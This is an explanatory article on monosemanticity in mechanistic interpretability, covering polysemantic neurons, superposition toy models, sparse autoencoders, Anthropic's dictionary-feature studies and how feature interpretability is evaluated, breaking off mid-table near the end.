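# Monosemanticity as a test of intelligibility, from neurons to dictionary features

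## From single neurons to feature directions

A part of a neural network is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computations. Researchers first have to choose which parts of the network to study. They began with single artificial neurons, but many of these were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated concepts. So they moved on to patterns spread across many neurons, which they extract with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Monosemanticity became the usual sign that a researcher had understood a part, though whether it is a good sign is disputed.

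### Why researchers began with neurons

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each position in the input (in a language model, each token, which is a word or a piece of one), a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. The vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The layers most relevant here compute weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then pass each sum separately through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector after that step. A direction is any weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another, so each neuron is also a direction, the one along its own axis.

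A layer's activation space has infinitely many directions, and the nonlinearity makes the neuron axes special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the next weights, the coordinates are completely different but the model computes the same thing. There is therefore no more reason to expect meaning in a single coordinate of an embedding than in any other direction. A ReLU prevents this change of coordinates because it acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for these axes. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron means, but a neuron may still have no simple meaning.

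Studying single neurons also had a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers spent about a century explaining brains cell by cell, with real success in the visual system. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar habit in machine learning. By 2016, researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand had found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation.

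The best early evidence that single neurons can be understood came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a family of neurons in one of its early layers that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Images optimised to excite one of these neurons showed curves, as did the photographs that excited it most. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation took over. They also found a curve-detecting algorithm in the weights that feed the neuron, and when they set all of those weights by hand to implement it, the handmade detector behaved much like the original. If every neuron were like this, understanding a network would be slow but straightforward.

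### Neurons with several meanings

Olah and colleagues reported a problem in the same article: InceptionV1 also contains a neuron, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The optimised images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, which is fairly convincing evidence that the neuron is not responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share.

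A neuron with several meanings also makes the weights around it hard to interpret. Researchers wanted to know what neurons meant so they could follow the connections between them and recover the network's algorithm. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible links, and nobody can consider those links separately.

Single neurons turned out to be harder to interpret in language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a very small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with one layer of 512 neurons. One of these neurons fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

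Single examples reveal little about the typical neuron. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. They gave GPT-4 the passages that most strongly activated a neuron and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to guess the neuron's activity on each token. The explanation's score was the match between guessed and real activity, a kind of measure researchers now call an automated interpretability score. In its post of the same title, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. The average was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). About 5,200 neurons, or 1.7 percent, meet a lower standard,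 with explanations that capture more than half of the variance in their activity.

The number of low-scoring neurons is not a count of polysemantic neurons, because a simple neuron can also score low if GPT-4 explains it badly. The OpenAI team found that humans wrote somewhat better explanations, though those also scored low. The team also raised the possibility that a neuron might represent a single concept for which humans have no word. Whether a neuron has "one meaning" depends partly on whose concepts one is using.

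The high scores deserve suspicion as well. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that had cleared 0.8. They checked for two different errors, and the corresponding measures recur throughout this subject:

- **Specificity** is how often the concept is present when the unit fires.
- **Sensitivity** is how often the unit fires when the concept is present.

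One neuron's explanation was "days of the week". It fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, a failure of sensitivity. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, a failure of specificity. Across the 300 neurons, which were among GPT-2's best-explained, sensitivity averaged 0.64 and specificity 0.50, so about half the time a neuron fired, the concept in its explanation was absent. Huang and colleagues call the 0.64 precision and the 0.50 recall because they treat the explanation as a prediction about the neuron. Treating the neuron as a detector of the concept would reverse those labels.

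These explanations scored well because Bills and colleagues computed each score on just ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". Passages containing "2001" are rare, so a sample of ten will almost never include one, and the explanation gets a perfect score even though half of it is wrong. Among the 300 audited neurons, the original scores had almost no correlation (−0.1) with how well the explanations did in the audit.

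Other ways of describing neurons have run into similar limits. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) covers a method that maps the token sequences on which a neuron fires. The method works well in early layers but gradually gets worse in later ones, and it works only on an uncommon kind of transformer. Another approach still describes individual neurons but allows each one several meanings. In *NeuronScope* (2026), several language-model agents sort the passages that strongly activate a neuron into groups and write a separate explanation for each group. This describes the neuron better but does not help much with the 25 links, because the neuron still passes on a single number regardless of which meaning activated it.

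### Superposition

The leading explanation for why training produces neurons like these is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. "Feature" here means an underlying feature, a property of the input that the model represents whether or not anyone has found it.

The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, and only two dimensions. Place their directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

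$$d_A = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Adding the directions of a set of features gives the point that represents the set. The point's first coordinate is 1 when only A is present and −0.5 when only B or only C is. Because this coordinate responds to all three features, anyone who studied it in isolation would call it polysemantic. (It is a neuron only in a loose sense, because this layer has no nonlinearity of its own.) Taking the dot product of the point with a feature's direction, then applying a ReLU, reads that feature back out.

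| Features present | Point in the plane | Readouts for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the overlap produces two false readings of −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the recovery is perfect. With two present, the readout still identifies the right pair, but each appears at half strength. With all three present, the directions cancel and none of the features is recovered.

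Whether this arrangement reduces error depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability p, always at strength 1, and add up the squared errors. The triangle's error is 0 when one feature is present, 0.5 when two are and 3 when all three are. The alternative is to give A and B an axis each and always output the average for C, which has an expected error of p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the triangle is worse, with an average error of 0.56 against 0.25. At p = 0.01 the triangle's error is about 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.0099, some 65 times larger. The two are equal at p = 1/3, and superposition gives the lower error when features are rarer than that.

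Elhage and colleagues showed that training finds such arrangements without help. They made up lists of features, each of which was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, and trained small networks to squeeze a list $x$ into fewer dimensions and rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, and $b$ is a learned offset, which can be negative to cut off small amounts of overlap. One experiment used 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the five most important. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them, starting with the less important ones. At first it placed them in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and later in more complicated shapes. For three equally important and equally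 sparse features in a plane, the best shape is the equilateral triangle above. A network without the ReLU never stored the additional features, however sparse they were.

In the same paper, Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in neurons by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer. When features were common, many neurons aligned with single features. Neurons became polysemantic when features were sparser, and at intermediate sparsity both kinds appeared in one network. The team also trained networks to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 neurons, a task that requires two neurons per feature if no neuron is shared. These networks used superposition once the features were sparse enough, which shows that superposition can support computation as well as storage. Many of their neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. The strongest activations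 of such a neuron seem to reflect a single feature, while the weaker ones look mixed, a pattern people had already noticed in language models. Judging a unit by its top examples can therefore make it look more monosemantic than it is.

It is harder to tell how much of this carries over to large models. The experimenters knew the features in the toy networks because they had put them there, but nobody has such a list for GPT-2. The argument that real models use superposition rests on their resemblance to the toy networks and on the enormous number of rare things language models have to represent. Elhage and colleagues point out that models know about people with only modest public profiles, including some of the paper's own authors, who presumably turn up less than once in a million tokens. Superposition does little harm when features are that rare. This is good circumstantial evidence, but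 the researchers themselves were unsure what would generalise.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is a property researchers observe in individual units, while superposition is a hypothesis about what causes it. Bricken and colleagues found a case where one occurs without the other.

A hypothetical model has a single neuron that either fires or does not. Each input belongs to exactly one of four equally common cases, A, B, C and D, and each case has a different correct next token. Like real language models, the model is trained with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token.

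In the first case, the neuron is monosemantic and fires only on A. It fires a quarter of the time, and the model then predicts A's token with certainty, so the loss is zero. The other three quarters of the time, the model can rule out only A, so it gives the tokens for B, C and D a probability of one third each, and the loss is ln 3. The average loss is 0.75 × ln 3, or about 0.82.

If the neuron instead fires on both A and B, the model splits its prediction evenly between two tokens when it fires and between the other two when it does not. The loss is always ln 2, or about 0.69. This polysemantic neuron achieves a lower loss than the one that fires on a single case, because dividing the cases evenly conveys more information than picking out one. The example involves no superposition, since the neuron never has to represent two features at once.

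Elhage and colleagues had listed three ways to deal with superposition: train models that do not have it, find the feature directions of an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. They expected that models without superposition were possible but would perform worse, and they thought that even an uncompetitive one would be a valuable research tool. So the Anthropic team tried to build such models by pushing them towards sparse activations, in the extreme case letting only one neuron fire at a time. This removes superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic, which the team explained with the four-case neuron. If a model trained on cross-entropy generally does better by representing many features ambiguously than a few cleanly, then removing superposition does not remove the incentive for polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the approach was "fundamentally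 non-viable" for language models.

One neuron is not enough to establish that conclusion, although the failed training runs also support it. The conclusion also concerns only one way of encouraging sparsity. Barez and colleagues still cover several methods for training more interpretable models in their 2026 survey, so researchers have not abandoned that approach. But in 2023 the argument was the deciding reason to leave training unchanged and decompose models afterwards.

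Decomposition has a technical advantage here because the tool that does it doesn't have to be trained on cross-entropy. Under squared error between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, the monosemantic and polysemantic versions of the four-case neuron tie at 0.5 each. Training a network on squared error therefore doesn't create the same pressure to merge meanings as training it on cross-entropy.

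### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units out of a large learned set. The idea descends from decades of work on sparse coding, the problem of writing signals as sums of a few elements from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues start from the assumption that an activation vector $x$ is approximately a sum of directions $d_i$, each multiplied by a strength $f_i$, with most of the strengths at zero:

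$$x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The SAE has to learn the directions, and it also has to learn how to compute the strengths from $x$. It does this in two steps. An encoder computes the strengths, and a decoder adds up the directions:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

If the layer has n neurons and the SAE has m units, then $W_e$ has m rows and n columns and $W_d$ has n rows and m columns. The columns of $W_d$ are the directions $d_i$, all of length 1. The offset $b_d$ sets a common starting point for all activation vectors, and $b_e$ sets how strong the evidence must be before a unit fires. Training minimises the average over many activation vectors of

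$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the strengths, which are never negative, and charges for the total at a rate λ that the researcher chooses. The charge is what makes the code sparse. (The directions need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise avoid the charge by making every strength tiny and every direction long.)

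Each unit of the SAE is a dictionary feature, which many papers call a latent. Its row of the encoder determines when it fires, and its column of the decoder gives the direction it writes. Dictionary features are produced by training the SAE, and researchers hope that each one matches an underlying feature of the model, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. In the triangle example, the match would be perfect as long as features appear one at a time. An SAE with three units whose encoder rows and decoder columns are $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$ turns the point (1, 0) into the strengths 1, 0, 0 and rebuilds it exactly.

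An SAE's dictionary size, or width, is its number of dictionary features, m. Its L0 is the average number of those features active on one input position, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Researchers report L0 but train on the sum of strengths, because a count has no useful gradient. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of their one-layer transformer, with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072, and mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of those features fires on Arabic script. The neuron whose activity correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so a neuron-by-neuron search would have missed the feature.

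Recovering thousands of feature strengths from 512 numbers is impossible in general. The problem is solvable only if we assume that nearly all of the strengths are zero, and even then the exact version is computationally intractable in the worst case. There are more powerful approximate methods than an SAE, and Bricken and colleagues tried several. They chose the SAE partly because it handles very large datasets and partly because a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot read. An SAE's encoder is one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, much like a layer of the model, so the model can plausibly detect what the encoder detects.

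### What counts as understanding a unit

An SAE is trained for accurate reconstruction and sparse codes. The hope is that this also produces dictionary features with one meaning, but the loss doesn't measure meaning, so researchers have to check for it separately. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would tell them whether an SAE had worked, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but did not find a satisfactory one. They used a mixture of signals instead, and the first on their list was whether the dictionary features seemed interpretable when inspected.

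A stricter standard is practical intelligibility, meaning that a person given a short account of a unit can predict when it is active and what it does. Bricken and colleagues set a similar standard. They want to be able to interpret the conditions under which a dictionary feature fires and its effects on later computation, and they want the two interpretations to agree. They also want the dictionary as a whole to account for a good part of what the layer does.

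Monosemanticity is only a partial test of intelligibility. It concerns what a unit responds to, and in practice mostly specificity, meaning whether the unit fires only for its concept. Bricken and colleagues put more effort into demonstrating this than sensitivity, meaning whether the unit fires whenever the concept appears, because a unit that fires only in one narrow context cannot be polysemantic in the way the citations-and-Korean neuron is. A unit can pass that test and still miss many cases of its concept, and passing doesn't show how the unit affects the model's output. When Huang and colleagues intervened on neurons whose explanations had scored well, they found little or no evidence that the neurons had the effects those explanations implied. The test also applies to one unit at a time, so it leaves open whether the dictionary is the right way to divide up the model. Bricken and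 colleagues declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

Some researchers think that having one meaning per feature is a sound test of intelligibility, or at least the best available, because dictionary features largely have the single meaning that neurons lacked. Others consider it necessary but not sufficient, and also want evidence about missed cases and causal effects before they call a unit understood. A third group thinks that the right units depend on the question a researcher is asking, so no set of units is correct in itself.

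## The case for one meaning per feature as the test

The case for monosemanticity as the test of intelligibility starts from the number of states a network can be in. Even if we record only whether each of the 512 neurons in Bricken and colleagues' small transformer is on or off, there are 2^512 possible patterns, more than 10^154, and each extra neuron doubles the number. Bricken and colleagues see no way to understand or even search such a space unless it breaks into independent parts that a person can understand one at a time. A person could read 4,096 descriptions, one for each dictionary feature, though it would be tedious.

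On this view, people can understand a network piece by piece only if each piece has one meaning. If ten active units each have four unrelated meanings, together they have 4^10 possible readings, about a million. The combination of active units usually rules out most of these, but a person who has to consult nine other units to interpret one is no longer understanding the parts separately. If each unit has one meaning, there is only one reading, and a unit's meaning stays the same whatever else is active.

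Another argument for the test is practical, since the obvious alternatives did not work. Bricken and colleagues tried defining the best dictionary as the one that minimised the total information in the SAE and the data, but that total did not generally match how interpretable the features seemed or how sparse they were. A person can at least read examples and check whether a feature has one meaning.

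### Three conditions on a good decomposition

The standard that Bricken and colleagues set for a useful dictionary comes down to three conditions:

- **Interpretable activation.** The description of when a feature fires holds up on varied data, possibly including artificial examples that researchers write to test it.
- **Consistent downstream effects.** What changing the feature's strength does to later layers fits that description.
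- **Coverage.** The features together explain a significant portion of what the layer does, as measured by the model's loss.

A dictionary that met all three would let researchers watch for a particular feature while the model runs, change the model's behaviour predictably, and show that the model used a given property of the input to produce its output.

Monosemanticity mainly tests the condition on activation. A feature with one meaning may have no influence on the output, and five perfectly monosemantic features would leave nearly all of the layer unexplained. A defender of the test can accept this and still argue that single meanings are needed first. Without a single description of when a feature fires, there is nothing for its effects to be consistent with, and a dictionary that reproduces the layer using features nobody can describe has not explained it.

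### The Arabic-script feature

The most detailed evidence concerns a few individual features, including the one for Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues wanted a measure of "Arabic script" that did not depend on anyone's impression of the examples, so they wrote a formula for it, which they call a proxy. For a string of text $s$, the proxy is

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

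which is high when the string is much more likely in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. Arabic script is a convenient choice because its characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, about 600 times the base rate. This share rises with how strongly the feature fires, from 25% when it is barely active to 98% when its strength is above 5. Even 25% is nearly 200 times the base rate.

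Bricken and colleagues argue that a feature's strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the model's predictions. This is a good argument for a one-layer model, where a feature's contribution to the output scores is almost proportional to how strongly it fires. They acknowledge that for deeper models the argument rests on conjecture and heuristics. They also think there may be some undetected polysemanticity in the weak activations, so they claim only that the features are much more monosemantic than neurons.

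The feature does less well on sensitivity. In a sample of random text, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the feature fires only on the last one. Other features cover both cases. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activity and the proxy was 0.74. For a rare concept and an on-or-off detector, correlation is roughly the square root of specificity times sensitivity, so a correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about two thirds. This is only a rough guide, because the published correlation also reflects how strongly the feature fires.

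Bricken and colleagues put specificity first because only false positives can make a feature polysemantic. If a feature fires on both Arabic and HTTP requests, a person who sees it fire does not know what it means. If it fires only on Arabic but misses some, its firing still means Arabic. The misses make it a worse detector, since they limit what can be concluded when it does not fire. The case for putting specificity first is strongest when another interpretable feature covers the misses, as happened here.

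The evidence on downstream effects is valuable because the SAE never had access to it. An SAE learns from activation vectors alone, so it could in principle find patterns in the text that the rest of the model ignores. Bricken and colleagues checked this in three ways:

- They multiplied the feature's direction by the model's output weights to see which next tokens it makes more likely. Most tokens were near zero, with a small separate group far to the right that consisted of Arabic characters and pieces of them.
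- They ablated the feature, meaning that they subtracted its contribution and let the model continue. In the example they show, predictions of the Arabic tokens got worse while the prediction of a full stop improved. The effect was larger where the feature had been more active.
- They pinned the feature at its highest observed strength while the model continued the sequence "1,2,3" up to 10. The model produced Arabic script instead of more numbers.

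The team also checked that the SAE had not simply rediscovered a neuron that already responded to Arabic. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. The feature's direction has weights with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. A second model, trained from a different random seed, had a closely matching feature.

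Bricken and colleagues chose this feature, and three others they studied the same way, because they were easy to test. The other three correlated with their proxies at 0.8 for DNA sequences, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The team attributes the low figure for base64 mostly to the proxy, which also counts hexadecimal strings, although those have a feature of their own. For DNA, nearly all the disagreements they inspected were real DNA that the proxy had missed, for example because of a space between triplets. These cases show that highly specific features exist. They also show that specificity is hard to measure even when a formula can define the concept, and no such formula exists for a concept like text about fantasy games.

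### How interpretable is a typical feature?

Bricken and colleagues tested whether ordinary features were as good by having one person rate features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater interpreted each one, then gave up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it, up to 3 for how well the predicted next tokens fitted it, and up to 3 for how specific it was, for a maximum of 14. The rater could give a further point when some predicted tokens did not fit but had clearly smaller effects than those that did.

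The team divided the range of activation strengths, from zero to a unit's maximum, into 11 equal intervals, sampled examples evenly from them, and scored each interval against the overall interpretation. The team saw relying on top examples, which can hide polysemanticity, as a weakness of its earlier work.

The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12, meaning the rater had a confident, specific interpretation that also fitted the feature's effects on the output. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. This difference is the best evidence that dictionary features tend to have the single meaning that neurons lack.

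This evidence has limits. The only rater, Adam Jermyn, was one of the paper's authors and had helped write the rubric. Blinding reduces the risk of favouring features, but one person's ratings cannot show whether other people would reach the same interpretations. The "typical" feature is also typical only of a filtered set, because the team excluded 168 features that never fired in 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million, together about 11% of the dictionary. The rubric also does not measure whether a feature misses cases of its concept, so a feature could score 14 and still have poor sensitivity.

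### Scoring by language model

Human rating is too slow for thousands of features, so Bricken and colleagues also used an automated procedure adapted from the one that OpenAI had applied to GPT-2's neurons. It has four steps:

1. Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, receives 49 short passages with the feature's activity on each token, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 9. It also sees which next tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, along with eight worked examples written by people.
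2. Claude writes a brief explanation of the feature, with instructions not to list specific tokens.
3. In a new session, Claude receives the explanation and 60 different passages with the activity removed. It predicts a number for every token. The passages have nine tokens each, so there are 540 predictions.
4. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and real activity, meaning how well the predictions put the tokens in the right order. If Claude predicts the same number everywhere, the score is zero.

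The choice of passages determines what the score measures:

| Kind of passage | For writing the explanation | For testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest firing | 10 | 6 |
| Twelve other activation intervals, two from each | 24 | 24 |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| The feature's top tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |

OpenAI scored explanations on top passages and random ones. For a rarely active feature, this mostly tests whether an explanation can separate strong firing from none. The additional intervals also test weaker firing. The passages with familiar tokens in new contexts test whether an explanation is too broad. If a feature fires on "the" only in machine-learning text, the explanation "the word *the*" will wrongly predict activity in other text and score lower.

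Features scored significantly higher than neurons on this test, in agreement with the human ratings. However, the result depends on the mix of passages. Features rarely fire in ordinary text, so the test uses passages with far more firing than a random sample would have. When the team reweighted the scores to correct for this, many features fell close to zero, while neurons changed less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the weighting, which makes the score depend almost entirely on text where the feature doesn't fire, so even a small rate of false alarms lowers it sharply. They are probably right that the reweighted score is a poor measure of meaning, but the drop does show that explanations good enough to track a feature on selected passages may not be good enough to predict it in ordinary text.

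A further test checked whether the explanation also predicted a feature's effects. Claude received the same explanation and judged whether the feature would make each of 100 tokens more likely to come next. The feature promoted half of these tokens and the rest were random, so guessing would give 50%. Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, and scores fell to about chance for a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights. Claude had seen the feature's ten most promoted tokens when it wrote the explanation, but the test used different ones. An explanation that gives a feature one meaning therefore carries some information about what a typical feature does, although Claude still misjudged about a quarter of the tokens on average.

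Working in parallel on a six-layer model, Cunningham and colleagues reached a similar result in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their dictionary features scored higher on automated measures of interpretability than directions found by other methods. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), an outside examination of this research, treats the interpretability of SAE features as one of the most basic claims in Anthropic's programme and points out that the claim relies on the automated procedure.

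### How much of the layer the features cover

The usual measure of coverage is the proportion of loss recovered. Researchers run the model three times: normally, with the layer's activations set to zero, and with the SAE's reconstruction in their place. If the losses are $L$, $L_0$ and $L_{SAE}$, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{SAE}}{L_0 - L}$$

The score runs from 0%, for a reconstruction no better than deleting the layer, to 100%, for a perfect one. The dictionary with 4,096 features scored 79%, and the largest, with 131,072, scored 94.5%.

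These percentages make the dictionary look somewhat better than it is, because deleting a layer damages the model so much that it is an easy baseline to beat. In informal experiments, Bricken and colleagues found that a transformer trained from scratch with a small layer could reach similarly high figures. They also expect a long tail of rare features, so each further gain in coverage may require many more features.

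Loss recovered also does not measure meaning, because the reconstruction uses every feature that fires, including those nobody has interpreted, at exactly the strength the SAE computed. A better measure would replace those strengths with the ones Claude predicts from the explanations and test how well the model still works. Bricken and colleagues proposed this but did not run it, because they estimated that with 100,000 features, a single passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. The evidence for single meanings and the evidence for coverage therefore come from separate tests, and neither measures how much of the layer the *interpretations* explain.

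### Scaling to Claude 3 Sonnet

These results came from a tiny model, and larger ones might not separate into features as neatly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream (the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to) halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving roughly 12 million that fired.

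Many of the features were much more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One fired on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and other invalid operations, so Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represented a broad range of errors in code, which the typo examples alone would not have shown.

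No formula can measure concepts like these, so Templeton and colleagues assessed specificity by having a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activations of each feature matched its description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). For the four features they studied this way, strong activations matched the descriptions very well and weaker ones less so. The bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The team had again picked features with straightforward interpretations, but randomly selected features also scored significantly higher than randomly selected neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

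The features also affected the model's behaviour in ways that fitted their descriptions. When the researchers gave the model a correct program and held the code-error feature at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message. With the feature at a large negative value, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output that the program would have produced without the bug. The model normally answered 2 when asked to run a function that multiplies 1 by 2, but with the addition feature held high it answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. These settings are far outside the normal range, so the experiments show what a feature can do more clearly than what it usually does.

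Sensitivity received even less attention than it had in 2023. Bricken and colleagues had tried to establish it for each feature, but Templeton and colleagues tried to establish only specificity and influence on behaviour. They explained that it is hard to collect text about a concept without bias, and that a feature may represent something narrower than is apparent from its examples. As a basic check, they confirmed that the bridge feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in various languages. They also said that their set of features was incomplete, and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether it faithfully captured the model's computations.

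### What Anthropic's researchers have said since

In its work from 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team still uses features as working units, but it has become more concerned with problems that single meanings do not solve. For example, even if every feature has one meaning, a weight between two features may not represent a real connection, because overlapping directions create weights between unrelated features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these weights a central issue for understanding a model's circuits in general. Avoiding them was the team's main reason for studying attribution graphs, which trace the influence of features for a single prompt.

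The usual evidence may also be too coarse to identify a feature's meaning. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both fire on the word "green", have similar top examples and promote similar tokens. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, both features were active. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature connects to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about the hex value of green. A defender of the test can reasonably reply that each feature had one meaning and the descriptions were wrong, but then reading top examples is not a reliable way to apply the test.

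A feature that responds to one exact phrase may be monosemantic and still be of little use to an auditor. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour, but says that many features are "boring" because they track syntax or particular tokens, and that even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations. The researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. A language-model judge preferred the resulting features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn, but they were worse for picking out that turn from ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features.

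Some of the team's newer methods do not inspect units for single meanings. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) observes that SAE outputs are still complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret. In its alternative, one copy of a model learns to describe an activation vector in ordinary text, and another learns to rebuild the vector from that text. The explanation is scored by how well the vector is rebuilt, so it must contain the information needed to rebuild it. This is close to the test that Bricken and colleagues lacked the resources to run. The explanations can still be wrong, and they sometimes include details that were never in the transcript.

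*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic, stays closer to the older picture, in which an activation is a sum of a few active directions, but it finds directions by their effects instead of by sparse reconstruction. For each token in the vocabulary, the method finds the direction that, averaged over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Each direction therefore comes with a one-token label, so nobody has to infer its meaning from examples. However, the basic method cannot find concepts that take more than one token to express, and it does not pick out most of the model's features.

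## The view that one meaning per feature is necessary but not enough

An explanation of a model's output usually involves many dictionary features. Monosemanticity is a property of individual features, so explanations that use a dictionary can be poor even if every feature in it has a single meaning. Zhang and Wang (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They point out that researchers have added tests of sparsity, reconstruction and unused features over the years without saying what purpose the tests serve together, and they try to derive such tests from a single purpose.

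That purpose is attribution, which means crediting an output to the units that contributed to it. Attribution can be accurate and still explain little. Suppose a model completes the argument "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal", and a method correctly finds that the token "Socrates" mattered most. The model might have used the token as a person's name, as the subject of a premise, as a slot in a pattern of reasoning or as a capitalised word. The finding doesn't distinguish these, because a token is the wrong unit. Zhang and Wang want units that a person can credit directly, without breaking them down further.

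### Five criteria for a set of units

Their derivation starts with a list of the concepts that a researcher wants to use in explanations. Ideally, each concept has its own unit and each unit has its own concept. There are four ways to fall short of this, and each gives a criterion:

- Monosemanticity: if one unit stands for two concepts, nobody can tell which of them deserves the credit when it fires.
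- No redundancy: if two units stand for one concept, the concept's credit is split between them, and a person who looks at only one will underestimate it.
- Completeness: if a concept has no unit, no explanation can mention it.
- No dead units: a unit that never fires stands for nothing.

The remaining criterion is that few units should be active on each input, because an explanation with a thousand terms is of little use to a human reader even if every term is clear.

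The table shows five small dictionaries for a model with three concepts. The numbers are units.

| Dictionary | Colour | Number | Place | Units with no concept | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | none | none |
| B | 1 and 4 | 2 | 3 | none | no redundancy |
| C | 1 | 2 | none | none | completeness |
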